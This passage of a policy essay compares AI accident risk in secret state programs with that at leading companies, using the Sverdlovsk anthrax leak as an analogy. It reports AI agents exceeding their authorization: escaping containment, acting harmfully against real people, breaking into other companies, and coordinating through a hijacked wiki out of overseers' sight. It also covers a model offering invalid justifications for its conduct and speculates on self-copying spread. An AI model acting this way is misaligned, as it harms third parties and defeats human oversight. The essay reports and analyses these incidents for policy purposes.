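Even a weak AI system could cause a disaster if an army gave it critical work that it couldn't do reliably. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, writes that AI systems have so far not been smart enough to analyze complex intelligence reliably, plan whole military operations or run cyber campaigns on their own. A lagging state may be more tempted than a leading one to use them for such work anyway, since it has no better system to wait for.

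### What does secrecy take away?

Outside testers can disagree with a developer in public, as METR did about the warning threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The study covered the AI agents these companies use internally. Such agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. A secret state program would allow no such study, and its own inspectors would report to the officials who wanted the system.

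Losing outside testing matters, but such testing is still immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. Even a cooperative company withholds a lot. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help competitors. The evaluators could at least tell readers about the removals, which no outsider could do for a secret program.

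Scientists in a closed laboratory can still read everything that AISI, METR and the companies publish, just as Soviet officials read American journals. It helps if their state is behind, because by the time it has a comparable model, others may have described how theirs went wrong. But the scientists would also need permission to act on a warning, and managers under pressure to catch up may not give it.

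### How often do errors happen?

Errors are the best-documented step in the argument. Anthropic has described four incidents in which it told a model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. To look for others, the company searched its old transcripts, had its own model, Claude, check 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

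The Next Web reports a longer lapse at Anthropic, which runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors, which totaled 133 million. Like the missing filter at Compound 19, this was an ordinary fault in a safety system that people assumed was working.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that an Anthropic model had taken harmful action against real people during an AISI test that July, and that it often gave invalid justifications for such conduct. Better settings could have kept the model off the internet, but they would not have changed how it behaved online, which is harder to fix.

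Developers do not always accept this distinction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that it could have handled the matter better. A secret program would have a stronger motive to blame misconfiguration, because a wrong setting can be one technician's fault, while a misaligned model would call the whole project into question.

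All the known cases come from organizations that published them or operate where others could do so, so we cannot use them to estimate the error rate in secret programs or compare it with the rate in open ones. But skilled staff with safety teams make such errors repeatedly, and it would be surprising if an army did much better.

The incidents also show that testing carries risks. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and turned off some of the model's safety filters to measure its full abilities. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A state that tested its AI systems less would avoid some such accidents, but it would know less about those systems.

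AISI found no evidence that the July incident caused real-world harm. People are known to make errors in handling advanced AI, but a disaster caused by such an error is still a prediction.

### How much would concealment delay the response?

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' unauthorized actions began on 25 July 2026. General security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff ended the tests within about an hour. AISI then notified the people and organizations affected and published an account. A volunteer who maintained one of the targeted software projects had already helped to contain the damage by spotting the danger and refusing to cooperate. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

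OpenAI handled its own incidents more slowly. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to coordinate their work. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public in September. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September review of the year, say that agents began escaping inside OpenAI in May and were breaking into other companies by July. They say the company only partly explained these incidents at the end of July, and that a METR investigation in August showed they were much worse than the first announcements had implied. The three campaign against advanced AI, so their tone is hostile, but a delay of weeks or months fits Moody's account of the wiki.

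A company in an open society can therefore also be slow to admit an accident, but it is much less able to keep it secret for long. By 30 September, METR's president was testifying about the incidents before a US Senate subcommittee (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Soviet and Russian governments took just over 13 years to admit publicly what had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

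California and New York have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Under the California law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if the model uses it against its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July incident injured nobody and its targets were outside the developer, so the California law would probably not have required a report.

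Foreign armies don't have to report to either state. A classified American program would be in a similar position, since U.S. states have little power to regulate the federal government. No treaty in force requires governments to tell one another about AI accidents.

### Where the comparison with anthrax fails

Anthrax is not contagious, so the release could not grow once the spores had left Compound 19, however long officials stayed silent.

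Software can copy itself. Suppose an escaped system doubled its number of copies every 12 hours. In the three days before AISI's alarm, it would have doubled six times, from one copy to 64. AISI reported no such spread in July, and growth at that rate could not last because a capable model would soon run out of suitable chips. But concealing an escape for a few days could still do more harm than it did at Sverdlovsk, and admitting it later might not undo the damage.

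An accident involving a secret AI program would also leave different evidence. Meselson and colleagues could still trace the anthrax years later because the victims had been downwind of the source. An AI agent can act on computers in several countries and disguise where its traffic comes from, so the locations of the affected computers may not point to the source. The fullest record would be the transcript of the system's actions, which the developer would hold. Anthropic could search for earlier incidents because it had kept its transcripts, but a ministry running a secret program could delete them.

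Yet investigators would not always need permission to enter the country responsible. Western scientists waited until 1992 to visit Sverdlovsk, but the foreign victims of an escaped AI system could start investigating the same day by comparing logs from the computers it attacked. They might well find out what the system had done without being able to prove who had built it.

A failure in a critical use would be more like the Soviet accident. It could happen in one place, and most of the victims might be the state's own soldiers or citizens. Officials could blame an operator, a storm or an enemy, as Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreigners might not have the logs they would need to disprove the claim.

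### Secretive states or leading companies?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at CNAS, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the greatest AI danger from China's secretive state was an accident, not deliberate use. They pointed to Beijing's ambition in AI, its tolerance of technological risk and its record of mishandling crises.

Their argument closely resembles the Soviet case, but it fits a secret Chinese military project better than it fits China's leading AI companies. Many of those companies let anyone download their models, so foreigners can test them. AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed one Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cybersecurity. China is also much closer to the frontier than Russia, Iran or North Korea, so its limited capabilities will stop being reassuring sooner.

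In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behavior in AI, warned that companies might use their most advanced systems internally, with little outside oversight, long before the public knew the systems existed. If these systems did much of a company's AI research, a misaligned one could influence its successors before anyone outside the company noticed.

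Events in 2026 supported part of this warning. In August, Anthropic reported that it had an internal system, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. AISI concluded from its own incident that harm may come from agents in internal research settings as well as from misuse of public models. Calvin complained that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks placed no binding limits on internal use, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. A company with an undisclosed model has some of the weaknesses of a secret state program, although its staff can resign and talk, and courts and legislatures can demand its records.

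Other critics think competition among leading developers is a larger problem than secrecy. Scher and colleagues describe developers as stuck in a collective action problem, where each may fear the outcome but gains little by stopping alone. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Governments add to the pressure. CNAS quotes a US defense document that describes moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

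On the other hand, the leading companies do respond to bad news. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after the incidents to improve safety. Publicity probably contributed to those decisions, and a secret program would have had none.

Whether a lagging state's secret program is more dangerous than a leading company's program depends on how much the state's weaker system lowers the risk and how much secrecy raises it. Suppose the company's best system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster, and the state's system would have a tenth of that chance if its developers took equal care. If secrecy triples the state's risk, its chance is 0.3 percent a year. Secrecy would have to multiply the risk more than tenfold to make the state program the more dangerous of the two.

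These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the effect of secrecy. But METR's reasoning implies that capability matters a great deal, and the leading companies have the most capable systems and run them at the largest scale, so they are currently the more likely source of a major accident with an escaped or misaligned system. That would change if a state stole a leading model, because it would have the capability without the people who knew the model's faults. The comparison also leaves out failures in critical uses, where a secretive army with a weak system could be the greater danger.

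Some people don't think accidents are the main danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. A state that doesn't use AI as a weapon would avoid that danger, but a secret program would still give later leaders the means to use AI that way.

### What could reduce the danger?

Publishing safety methods would help rivals as well as allies, and would reach even a program that no government admits to having. American officials did something similar during the nuclear arms race. In the early 1960s they shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States benefited because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been aimed at Americans.

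Sharing is harder with AI because safety and capability overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Details that would help a rival prevent an accident may also help it build a stronger system, which is why Anthropic removed so much from METR's assessment. Cotra writes that legal and social barriers make it hard for companies to share details privately, and that they learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, which often leave out the practical details. Methods for monitoring agents and containing tests seem the best ones to publish in more detail, because they limit a system more than they improve it.

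A hotline would let one government warn another that an AI system had escaped. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any nuclear accident that might lead to a detonation or a war. Both countries openly had nuclear weapons, so such a warning would not reveal a secret program. A few months later the Soviet Central Committee approved the expansion of the biological program. The Soviet Union was never likely to give a similar warning about anthrax, because reporting a leak from Compound 19 would have revealed that program.

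Because no treaty bans frontier AI, a government could report an accident without admitting a violation. A future ban would discourage such reports unless it promised some leniency to states that reported quickly. But a cheating state could then report a minor accident to excuse a major breach. The ban could limit leniency to the accident itself and still let inspectors investigate the program behind it.

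Insiders are best protected where they need it least, such as at commercial AI companies. When the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he could say publicly that "neither company is acting responsibly", as Franzen quotes him. SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. An engineer in a secret military laboratory would have neither the freedom to speak publicly nor this legal protection. An offer of asylum abroad might encourage someone to expose a hidden project, but asylum would take far too long during an accident. The engineer would need a way to send an anonymous technical warning within hours to people who could act on it, such as the security teams that protect networks in other countries.
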